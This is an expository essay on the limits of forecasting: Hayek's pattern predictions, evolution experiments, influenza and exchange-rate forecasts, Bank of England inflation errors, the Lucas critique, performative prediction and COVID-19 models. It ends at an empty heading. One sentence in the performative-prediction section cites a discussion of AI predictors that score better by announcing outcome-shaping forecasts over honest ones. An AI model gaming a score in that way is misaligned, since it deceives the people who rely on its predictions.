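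Complexity alone doesn't prevent precise forecasts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet physicists can calculate its pressure from averages, without following any single molecule. In a market, it also matters who deals with whom and what each person knows, so averages cannot replace facts about individuals. Hayek took this distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who called the two cases unorganised and organised complexity. Hayek concluded that economists could never collect all the facts that determine prices, even if their equations were correct.

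If traders are free to ship wheat between two ports, economists can forecast that its prices there will be close together, even if they cannot forecast whether a tonne will cost $200 or $400. Suppose shipping a tonne from one port to the other costs $10. Prices of $200 and $230 cannot last, because traders will buy in the cheaper port and sell in the other until the gap shrinks to about $10.

### Why Hayek thought patterns were testable

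In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), Hayek argued that precise and vague predictions differ only in degree. In a passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), he compares giving the exact second of tomorrow's full moon with saying only that the moon will not be full tomorrow. Both are predictions because both could turn out false. A traveller may gain more from learning that there is no water on her route than from most precise statements.

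On this view, a prediction's content depends on how much it excludes. Suppose the price in each port could be any whole number of dollars from 101 to 500, which allows 160,000 pairs of prices. The two prices differ by $10 or less in only 8,290 of these pairs, so the wheat forecast rules out about 95% of them without naming a price. If we then learn that wheat costs $300 in one port, only 21 pairs remain.

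Forecasters may also have overlooked a cause, as Mill warned, and *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes this lack of theory from a lack of data. Economists who do not know about a tax on wheat entering one of the ports may wrongly rule out a $30 gap. The more causes a system has, the more of them forecasters are likely to miss, and the less they can safely rule out. Hayek (1964) acknowledged in *The theory of complex phenomena* that theories therefore become harder to refute as scientists study more complex systems, but he thought this was worth accepting. In his Nobel lecture, he called pattern predictions a "second best", but preferred them to precise forecasts that were probably false.

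Hayek also thought such forecasts were good enough for some kinds of action. He wanted governments to treat society the way a gardener treats plants, by providing conditions in which they grow well, rather than the way a craftsman treats his work, by shaping each part. A gardener who knows that tomatoes need light cannot predict how many a plant will bear, but she has good reason to move it out of the shade.

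### What evolutionary theory rules out

Hayek's leading example of a theory that predicts only patterns was Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection. When organisms inherit differences that affect how many offspring they leave, the helpful differences tend to become more common. Nobody could have deduced from this that giraffes would evolve. But Hayek argued in 1964 that the theory would be refuted if horses suddenly gave birth to foals with wings, or if cutting off a hind paw from generation after generation of dogs led to puppies born without that paw.

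Some people did expect results like the second one. In the 1880s the biologist August Weismann cut the tails off mice for five generations to see whether their young would inherit the loss, but all 901 young had normal tails. Darwin himself believed that animals could inherit some changes their parents had acquired during life. Natural selection rules out the puppies only in combination with a modern theory of heredity, so Hayek's example tests the two together.

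Evolutionary theory also supports predictions about fossils. In an example from TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy*, biologists who think ants descend from wasps should expect to find ancient insects with features of both. In 1967 Edward Wilson and two colleagues described one from amber about 90 million years old, with jaws like a wasp's and a gland found only in ants.

Forecasting the future of a living species is harder, because its survival depends on its surroundings, which biologists usually cannot forecast. Michael Scriven, whose attack on the symmetry thesis drew on evolution, pointed out that biologists can still make conditional forecasts. For example, if dry land floods, the animals that can swim are more likely to survive.

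The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant saw something similar among finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. In 1977 a drought left mainly large, hard seeds, and birds with deep beaks survived more often. The average beak was about 9.4 millimetres deep before the drought and about 10.0 millimetres deep among the survivors. If the young inherit about 70% of such a difference, their beaks should average 9.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 9.8 millimetres, close to what the Grants found. After heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and birds with smaller beaks did better.

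In 2002, after 30 years of measurements, the Grants concluded that evolution is predictable in the short term when biologists know the strength of selection and inheritance, but unpredictable in the long term because the environment changes. Hunt goes further in *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection*, arguing that biologists can predict evolution accurately only in the simplest circumstances. Even on Daphne Major, a fairly simple case with few species and one dominant change in the food supply, the forecast depended on measuring which birds had survived.

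### Resistance to antibiotics

The Grants had to wait for a drought, but doctors change bacteria's environment whenever they prescribe antibiotics, which favor resistant bacteria. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant. At a London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Fleming had the general pattern right, but much of this increase came from strains that could already destroy penicillin and were now spreading from patient to patient.

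Not every bacterium becomes resistant. Doctors have treated *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes strep throat, with penicillin for about 80 years without finding a fully resistant strain in a patient. There is good evidence for forecasting that antibiotics will select for resistant bacteria where any exist, but it would be wrong to forecast that every bacterium will soon resist every antibiotic.

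Even so, knowing the pattern was enough to improve treatment. Suppose a patient with tuberculosis has 100 million bacteria, of which one in a million resists drug A by chance and one in 100 million resists drug B. About 100 will survive drug A alone, and about one will survive drug B alone. If resistance to each drug arises independently, one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both, so the chance that this patient has one is about one in a million. Doctors can therefore expect two drugs together to prevent resistance without knowing which mutations would have caused it. In a British trial published in 1950, resistance to streptomycin appeared in about two-thirds of the patients who took that drug alone, but in about a tenth of those who also took a second drug.

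### Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have recently made more specific forecasts than these, mostly over short periods. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* reports that forecasting is most promising over short and intermediate periods because chance plays a large part in evolution. But one experiment has produced a good forecast over thousands of generations.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria grow back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. Relative fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the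 ancestors' when the two compete.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for the rise in fitness over 50,000 generations. One formula had fitness approaching a fixed limit. The other, a power law, had it rising ever more slowly without limit, roughly as

w = (1 + 0.005t)^0.095,

where w is relative fitness and t is the number of generations. This gives 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.55 after 20,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. When they fitted both formulas to the first 20,000 generations only, the power law came close to the later measurements, while the formula with a limit gave values that were too low. Those measurements already existed, but in 2015 the team tested the power law on 10,000 further generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions, and it again did better. The researchers could also derive it from a mechanism, by assuming that helpful mutations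 add less when bacteria are already fit and that different helpful mutations compete with one another.

The formula forecasts average fitness but not how the bacteria will achieve it. Some changes happened repeatedly, such as the loss of the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, which occurred in all twelve populations within 2,000 generations. But after about 31,000 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Citrate had been in the liquid from the start, yet none of the other eleven populations had done this by generation 60,000.

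Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen bacteria from earlier generations of this population and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later regained the ability to use citrate, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it possible. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues produced 46 citrate-using strains within 12 to 100 generations by keeping *E. coli* for long periods with citrate as the main food left. So the change is rare under Lenski's conditions but not under Van Hofwegen's.

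*Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* reports that identical populations in identical conditions often evolve in surprisingly similar ways, but that even minor differences in their earlier evolution can change the result. The usual explanation is that a mutation's effect depends on the other mutations a bacterium carries. Someone who knew about natural selection in 1988 could have forecast that all twelve populations would become fitter, but not that one of them would start feeding on citrate.

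### Next winter's influenza

Vaccine manufacturers need a more specific forecast. Each February the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends influenza strains for the northern hemisphere's autumn vaccines. A type of influenza called H3N2 evolves quickly, so the viruses circulating by winter may differ from those in the vaccine. In the winter of 2014–15, when most H3N2 viruses in the United States had evolved to differ from the vaccine strain, vaccination reduced medical visits for influenza by only about 19%.

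In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that estimates an influenza virus's fitness from its mutations. It counts mutations as helpful to the virus if they change the parts that human antibodies recognise, and most others as harmful. On past seasons, it correctly forecast growth for 93% of the groups of related viruses that grew and decline for 76% of those that shrank. Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman used only the viruses' family tree, assuming that a branch that has recently split many times is growing. Their method gave useful predictions in 16 of 19 years, but came close to the best possible prediction in only 30% of cases.

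A later test made these successes look less impressive. If selection keeps favouring a mutation, one that has risen to 30% of viruses should usually continue to rise. In 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix, Neher and two colleagues found that such a mutation's chance of spreading to all viruses was about 30%, as it would be without any selection. The family-tree method still picked viruses similar to future ones, but mainly because it tended to choose typical viruses. Simply choosing the most typical current virus would therefore be a hard baseline to beat.

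*Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models* argues that forecasting evolution requires measurable selection, since without it all variants are equally likely to succeed. The influenza results show that measurable selection is not enough. Human immunity puts strong pressure on the virus to change, but it does not favour the same mutations for long enough to make their rise easy to forecast.

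Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported better results in 2025 with VaxSeer, a system that uses neural networks to choose vaccine strains. In nine of ten past seasons, its H3N2 choices matched the circulating viruses better than the WHO's did. For H1N1, another type of influenza, its choices were as good or better in six of the ten. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which viruses had circulated when they designed the test. Shortly after the WHO's February 2025 recommendation, a new branch of H3N2 called subclade K began to spread and became dominant in many countries the following winter. Early British data suggested that the vaccine reduced hospital visits for influenza by 70–75% in children but only 30–40% in adults.

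### Telling an informative pattern from an empty one

Some critics think pattern predictions are too weak to reveal a mistake in a theory. Scheall, in *Slaves of the defunct*, makes this objection to Hayek's own theory of booms and busts. According to Hayek, when banks lend at interest rates that are too low, businesses invest in projects that turn out to be unprofitable, and the boom ends in a bust. But he didn't say when the bust would come, so Scheall compares him to a sage who predicts rain every day and is eventually right.

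Once a forecast has a time limit, we can estimate how much it rules out. The United States had 13 recessions between 1945 and 2020, about one every six years. If recessions came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 81% in any ten years and 28% in any two. Predicting a recession "eventually" rules out nothing, and predicting one within ten years rules out little. Only a forecast for a much shorter period would tell us much about the theory if it came true.

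Scheall also argues that no pattern prediction is testable, because the forecaster, like a defender of tendencies, can always blame a failure on something unknown. But this argument would make predictions in astronomy untestable too. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet, and he was right. Such excuses are easier to make about an economy, where many more facts are unknown, so forecasters should say beforehand what they would accept as a failure.

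Cleland describes a search for fossils by the geologist Peter Ward. If a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, it probably killed the ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, at the same time. Ward looked in Spain for ammonite fossils just below the layer of clay that marks the impact, but the closest one was 10 metres down, which suggested that ammonites had died out thousands of years earlier. He then looked in France and found plenty of them right up to the layer. Cleland concludes that Ward had predicted only that such fossils existed somewhere. He could have kept looking indefinitely without having to admit that the prediction had failed.

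Yet the French fossils were good evidence, because they were hard to reconcile with the rival view that ammonites had gradually died out before the impact. Hayek's successful forecasts do not always count against rival views in this way. In his Nobel lecture he warned that unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. American unemployment did reach 10.8% in late 1982, while the central bank was bringing inflation down. But Milton Friedman's followers and the Keynesians whom Hayek was criticising also expected unemployment to rise if the government or central bank restricted spending. The outcome therefore gave little support to Hayek's own explanation, that inflation had drawn workers into the wrong industries. A forecast of which industries would lose the most jobs would have tested it better.

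Wiser and his colleagues had such a test because their two formulas gave different values for later generations. Weismann had one too, since people who believed that animals inherit injuries expected some of his mice to have shorter tails.

Pattern predictions can guide action, despite the other common objection that they are too weak to do so. In treating tuberculosis, doctors needed to know only that resistance to two drugs at once is very rare. The objection is stronger against the lesson Hayek drew for governments. DBx thinks the economist's most important practical role is to warn the public that governments cannot achieve much of what people expect of them. Some of these warnings are informative. If a government holds the price of wheat far below what buyers will pay, economists can forecast a shortage without knowing its size. But the claim that a government will do less harm by leaving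 the economy alone is also a forecast. To support it, economists would have to compare the size of the harms on each side, and Hayek himself said that they usually cannot measure them.

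## Why do economic forecasts fail?

Hayek doubted that economists could forecast particular prices. In the early 1980s Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested forecasts of one kind of price, the exchange rate between currencies.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested how well three leading models of the day forecast exchange rates. All three explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates, and two also used expected inflation. Meese and Rogoff fitted the models to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976, then forecast the dollar's value up to a year ahead against the German mark, the yen, the pound and an average of currencies. They added the next month's data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until June 1981.

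To give the models an advantage, they supplied the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster could have known. The models still did no better than assuming the exchange rate would not change. The table gives typical errors in twelve-month forecasts for a version of the models that used price levels instead of money supplies.

| Dollar against | "No change" | The three models |
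|---|---|---|
| Mark | 13.0% | 15.3–17.5% |
| Yen | 18.3% | 20.6–21.8% |
| Pound | 10.0% | 12.3–14.8% |
| Average of currencies | 8.7% | 9.5–10.5% |

"No change" was also a poor forecast, with a typical error of 18% for the yen. A few of the many variants that Meese and Rogoff tried beat it, but none did so consistently.

Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, replied that beating a forecast of "no change" is too strict a test, because a correct model should usually have little power to forecast exchange rates. If traders knew that the pound would be worth 10% more next year, they would buy pounds now, and the price would rise today. After that, only news would move it. This is a good defence of a model that fails to forecast in real time, but a weaker reply to Meese and Rogoff's test, which gave the models much of the news in advance, though not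 changes in what traders expected of the more distant future.

Exchange rate models have since started to work better. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) found that a standard model accounts for 25–40% of the variation in the dollar's monthly changes against seven currencies between 1999 and 2023. The same model fitted badly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Engel and Wu suggest that central banks in those years did not respond firmly enough to inflation, so exchange rates could move simply because traders expected them to. They argue that this was no longer possible once central banks credibly aimed for low inflation. Their model uses the same month's interest rates and measures of financial risk, so a forecaster would have to forecast those first. In a survey of attempts to forecast exchange rates, the economist Barbara Rossi found that simple models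 with few estimated numbers had the most success, and that "no change" was the hardest baseline to beat.

### Missed recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares private economists' average forecasts of economic growth with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession. There were 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. In April of the year before, forecasters expected only five of them, and they also predicted eight recessions that did not happen.

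The forecasters were right in 1,150 cases about whether output would fall, while someone who always predicted no recession would have been right in 1,153. The forecasters caught up slowly, and in October of the recession year they were still predicting growth in 35 of the 153 recessions. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

This count is a little unfair because a growth forecast is a single number. An economist who thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession will still forecast growth, and only a stated probability could show whether she saw the danger. But the errors were also large. In recession years, growth was on average almost six percentage points below the forecast made the previous April.

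### The inflation of 2021–22

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, tries to keep inflation at 2%. In late 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, more than eight points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), its typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the forecasts of six other central banks had deteriorated about as much as the Bank's. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, the disruption of supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But he also found that some of the Bank's software was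 out of date and that its main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff also tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, which could hide a change in how the economy worked.

Bank staff later tested how much of the error came from events nobody had foreseen. They put the energy prices that followed into the models behind the August 2021 forecast, much as Meese and Rogoff had done with exchange rates. Energy accounted for about half of the error at the peak, and other global factors for most of the rest. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate, concludes from this that the forecast was not really a failure. He points out that it was conditional on an assumed path for energy prices, which prices did not follow.

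He is right about energy, but part of the remaining explanation relies on hindsight. Global export prices raised British inflation by more than the models implied, and staff estimated this extra effect afterwards from the inflation figures. Someone using the Bank's models in 2021 who already knew those export prices would still have forecast too little inflation.

The Bank accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It has improved how COMPASS handles energy, and it now publishes scenarios alongside its forecast. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The July report included a central projection again.

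Forecast errors have continued despite better tools. Taylor says that between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank of England repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecasts and raise its unemployment forecasts. He partly blames the Bank's practice of assuming that interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices, which was higher than the path traders expected. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected outside economists' reactions to the Bernanke review, found much discussion of an alternative the review had not addressed, in which the committee would publish the interest rates it intends to set.

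### The Lucas critique

A model can fit all the past data and still fail as soon as a government acts on it. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976.

Suppose that unemployment is normally 5%, and that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed on their wages, workers become cheaper relative to what they produce, so firms hire more. For many years people expect inflation of 2%, while actual inflation varies from year to year.

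| Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 6%, held for years | 6% | 5% |

An economist who has only the inflation and unemployment figures in the first four rows will find that they fit the formula unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation perfectly. This seems to show that a government can keep unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%. The government tries this, and at first it works. But people notice that prices are rising by 6% a year and ask for wages to match. Once they expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has higher inflation without lower unemployment. Getting unemployment back to 3% would take 10% inflation, and that would work only until people expected it too.

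Lucas concluded that economists who want to forecast the effects of a policy need models whose parameters stay the same when policy changes. Such parameters might describe what people want and what firms can produce. The economist can then work out how people will behave under the new policy. In the example, the 6 in the fitted formula would change, because it depends on the 2% that people used to expect. The 0.5 might change too, because Lucas's earlier work suggested that firms learn to respond less to inflation where it is erratic.

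Events in the 1970s seemed to support Lucas. In the United States, inflation was about 5.5% and unemployment 3.5% in 1969, and by 1975 both were around 9%. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had said in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last, which was a good pattern prediction. But oil prices had also risen sharply in 1973–74, and Lucas's opponents could reasonably blame oil for much of the rise in both.

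Many central banks now use models of the kind Lucas recommended, built on the decisions of households and firms. The Bank of England compared its published forecasts for 2015–25 with what one such model, COMPASS, would have produced alone, and with a statistical rule that forecasts each variable from its own past values. In the table, a number above 1 means the method had larger errors than the published forecasts.

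| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, from past values | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, from COMPASS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output growth, from past values | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output growth, from COMPASS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, from past values | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, from COMPASS | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

COMPASS forecast inflation slightly better and wages much worse a year ahead. The inflation result overstates its accuracy, because staff had improved this version after seeing the energy shock. The Bank uses purely statistical models for the first two quarters of its forecasts because they tend to be more accurate.

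Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak also found in 2010 that a well-known model of this kind forecast American inflation and growth very poorly, as did statistical models and the Federal Reserve's staff. They added that the model itself partly implies this result. A central bank that does its job well offsets any rise in inflation it can foresee, so the remaining movements are mostly ones nobody foresaw.

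None of this refutes Lucas. In the example, the fitted formula forecast perfectly as long as policy stayed the same, so comparing forecasts in ordinary years cannot show the advantage of a model built to survive a change of policy. A fair test would compare how well models forecast the effects of a policy change, but there are few such changes to learn from. A model built on people's decisions can also fail that test if it is wrong about how people form their expectations.

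### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the Lucas example people react to a policy, but they may also react to the forecast itself. A system whose members do this is called reflexive. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the best-known case, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot turn its loans into cash quickly enough, and it fails. If depositors had believed a forecast that the bank would survive, that forecast would also have come true.

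Other forecasts fail because people react to them. If an official warns of a potato shortage, farmers may plant more potatoes and prevent it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that his conclusion does not follow.

Suppose a town publishes a forecast of how full its beach car park will be on Sunday, and drivers stay away if they expect it to be crowded. The share of the car park that fills is 0.8 minus half the published forecast. If the town publishes 0.8, the car park will be 0.4 full. If it publishes 0.4, the car park will be 0.6 full. A forecast x comes true only if x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives x ≈ 0.533.

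Some published forecast will match the outcome it influences whenever people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the town publishes 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 1, the outcome cannot be higher. So for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, the forecast and the outcome must be equal. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved this with a fixed-point theorem.

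Their proof does not give a way to find the number. In this case, the town could publish the previous Sunday's result as its forecast each week. Starting from 0.8, it would publish 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, and each error would be half the size of the last. But if drivers reacted more strongly, so that every extra point in the forecast cut the outcome by 1.5 points, this method would fail because each error would be 1.5 times the size of the last.

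Sometimes no public forecast can be correct because people react to it. If drivers fill 80% of parking spaces when the forecast is below 50% and only 20% otherwise, every forecast will be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that markets have this problem too. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

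### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have recently returned to the problem because organisations increasingly use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and act on the predictions. A lender may charge a customer more because a program predicts that he will default, and the higher payments may push him into doing so. Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its name and basic definitions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if no other available model would have a lower error on the data that result from its use. A model is optimal if no other available model, used in its place, would have a lower error on the data that result from that other model's use.

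Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in how people react. Forecasters don't have to know these reactions beforehand, because they can learn from observed outcomes, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The method may choose between forecasts at random. In the car park where no single forecast comes true, the town could publish 0.5 on half of the Sundays and a number just below 0.5 on the others, and the car park would then be half full on average.

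This is useful in a hospital with thousands of similar patients, but a country has a recession only every few years, and people may react differently each time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the results to achieve a form of stability without assuming anything about how people respond.

Accurate predictions of this kind may still be useless. Suppose people believe a forecaster so completely that an event's probability becomes whatever she announces. If she always says 50%, the event happens half the time and she is perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.25. If she always says 100%, the event always happens and her score is a perfect 0. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but the first has the worst score she could have received. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable models can likewise settle on the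 worst one.

Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem either. The Brier score, where lower is better, reliably rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the announced forecast. The honest forecast is 75%, because announcing it makes the probability 75%, and its expected score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Announcing 100% raises the probability to only 90%, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected score is better, at 0.10. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses this as a problem for AI systems trained to predict.

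### Which failures could better understanding cure?

Tony Lawson argued that economists forecast badly because they treat the economy, which is an open system, as if it were closed. He may be right, but a central bank couldn't use this explanation to work out what to fix.

Better economics would not have helped the Bank of England predict that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, or when the government would end its scheme for paying the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. The government kept changing the end date, which is one reason a simple extrapolation beat the Bank's unemployment forecasts. But economists can improve conditional forecasts, such as how much inflation will follow if gas prices double.

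Understanding can help most when people's behaviour changes. After 2022 the Bank's forecasts of inflation two or three years ahead kept turning out too low, even though it already knew about the rise in energy prices. Higher prices had probably led workers to ask for higher wages, which raised prices again. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank had relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting inflation to return to 2% soon. Bernanke recommended that it stop assuming this always holds. An economist who understands the Lucas critique knows to watch for such a change, but she still has to measure how quickly people's expectations move, and past data may not help much if inflation has been low for decades.

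When forecasts fail because of poor data, the remedy is better surveys. Britain's statistics office has struggled to get enough people to answer its labour market survey, so forecasters have not known the current unemployment rate precisely. The office has also made unusually large revisions to its output figures. The Bank of England's growth forecasts look better against the first published figures than against the revised ones, so some of its errors came from starting with inaccurate data about the economy, just as weather forecasts can go wrong because of inaccurate data about current conditions.

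Forecasters may also have reasons not to say what they believe. An and colleagues note that an economist may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than she gains by correctly predicting one. But forecasters also missed economic booms. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues think this suggests a lack of information more than a lack of incentives. This evidence is not decisive, since an economist afraid of standing out would also avoid predicting booms.

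They also found that forecasters revise slowly and repeatedly in the same direction, so a cut to a growth forecast is likely to be followed by another. A forecaster who noticed this pattern could make the whole cut at once, without knowing anything more about the economy.

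## Did mechanistic models forecast COVID-19 better than statistical ones?

Epidemiologists can explain the growth and decline of epidemics much more precisely than economists can explain inflation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this knowledge did little to improve forecasts a few weeks ahead. It was more useful for studying unprecedented situations, such as a mass vaccination campaign.

### Two kinds of model

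A mechanistic model calculates how infections pass from person to person. In the simplest version, each of N people is susceptible, infected or recovered. If S people are susceptible and I are infected, the daily changes are

change in susceptible = −βSI/N

change in infected = βSI/N − γI

change in recovered = γI

where β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. If β is 0.48 and γ is 0.2, people stay infectious for five days on average, so at the start each infects 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 others. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number, or R0. As people become immune, the reproduction number R falls to R0 × S/N. The number of infected people starts to shrink when R drops below 1, which in this case happens when fewer than 42% of people are still susceptible.

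A statistical model forecasts without representing transmission. Robert Walraven's model, catalogued in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024), fits a lopsided bell curve using four numbers: its height, its position, how fast it rises and how fast it falls. Other statistical models forecast next week's cases from those of the past few weeks, or use a neural network trained on past data.

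*An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* describes the usual trade-off between statistical and mechanistic models. A fitted curve stays valid only while conditions stay the same. Transmission equations can handle a change such as the end of a lockdown, but they contain many parameters that are hard to estimate.

The most important of these is R, and small errors in it lead to large errors in forecast cases. With five days between one infection and the next, 55 days allow 11 rounds of infection. An R of 1.2 then multiplies cases by 1.2¹¹, or about 7, while an R of 1.4 multiplies them by about 40.

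| R | Cases after 7 days | After 28 days | After 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 0.6 | × 0.3 |
| 1.2 | × 1.3 | × 2.8 | × 7 |
| 1.4 | × 1.6 | × 6.6 | × 40 |

If a forecaster thinks R is 1.2 when it is 1.4, the forecast will be about 20% too low after a week and more than 80% too low after 55 days. Errors in the starting state matter less than in weather forecasting. During an epidemic's early growth, a starting count that is 10% too low makes the forecast only about 10% too low throughout. The larger problem is that R depends on what people do next. If they cut their contacts by a quarter, an R of 1.2 becomes 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks.

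### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known projections of the pandemic in *Report 9*. They simulated individuals in Great Britain and the United States who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed an R0 of 2.4, based on the early epidemic in Wuhan, and estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die.

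In the simulation, if nobody did anything to slow the virus, 81% of people would catch it, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. With an R0 of 2.4, the basic equations give a similar result, with 88% of people eventually infected. That is somewhat more than in the simulation, where people mix less evenly. If 81% of Great Britain's 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of them died, there would be about 470,000 deaths.

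Ferguson and colleagues also simulated two kinds of policy. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others for a few months might halve the deaths, but hospitals would still need eight times as many critical care beds as they could provide. Distancing the whole population could shrink the epidemic, but cases would rebound if people relaxed the measures before there was a vaccine, which might take 18 months or more.

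These forecasts were conditional. The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed what the report called the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures" and no voluntary changes in behaviour. Britain ordered people to stay at home a week later, so the condition never held. The lower death toll therefore doesn't show that the model failed, although critics later cited it as proof and many people remembered the figure as an unconditional forecast. More than 150,000 people in Britain died of COVID-19 in the next two years despite lockdowns and vaccines, so several hundred thousand deaths without them is plausible, but nobody can check the exact figure.

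A better criticism is that the report compared each policy with a future in which people did not change their behaviour on their own, although it stated that they were very likely to do so even without government orders. The report itself may have frightened some into staying at home. Estimating how many lives a lockdown would save requires comparing it with what people would have done anyway, and the simulation did not estimate that.

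### The IHME curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began with a statistical method, fitting a bell-shaped curve to each American state's deaths and using Wuhan, where deaths had already peaked, as a guide. In late March 2020 its researchers forecast about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months. On 8 April they lowered the forecast to about 60,000 by early August, with an upper limit of about 127,000. On 4 May they raised it to about 134,000. The actual number was about 155,000.

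The early forecasts gave ranges that were too narrow even for the next day. Roman Marchant and colleagues found that as many as 70% of states' death counts fell outside ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

Someone who understood transmission had good reason to distrust IHME's bell curve, which falls as quickly as it rises. If each infected person infects 2.4 others on average before a lockdown and 0.9 during it, cases double every four days at first but then take 33 days to halve. American deaths did fall slowly, and in May 2020 IHME added transmission equations to its model.

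IHME's new version did better. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, a comparison by a group that included IHME researchers, found that among models released in July 2020, IHME's had the lowest typical error in global deaths after 12 weeks, at 23.7%. Later global projections from Imperial College had an error of 98.8%, so using transmission equations did not guarantee accuracy.

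*Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, October 2020) used IHME's new model to project about 511,000 American deaths by the end of February 2021, which was within a few thousand of the actual total. However, the projection assumed that states would bring back restrictions when daily deaths passed eight per million, and most states did not. Because that assumption was false, the projection's accuracy is weak evidence for the model.

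### What the Forecast Hub found

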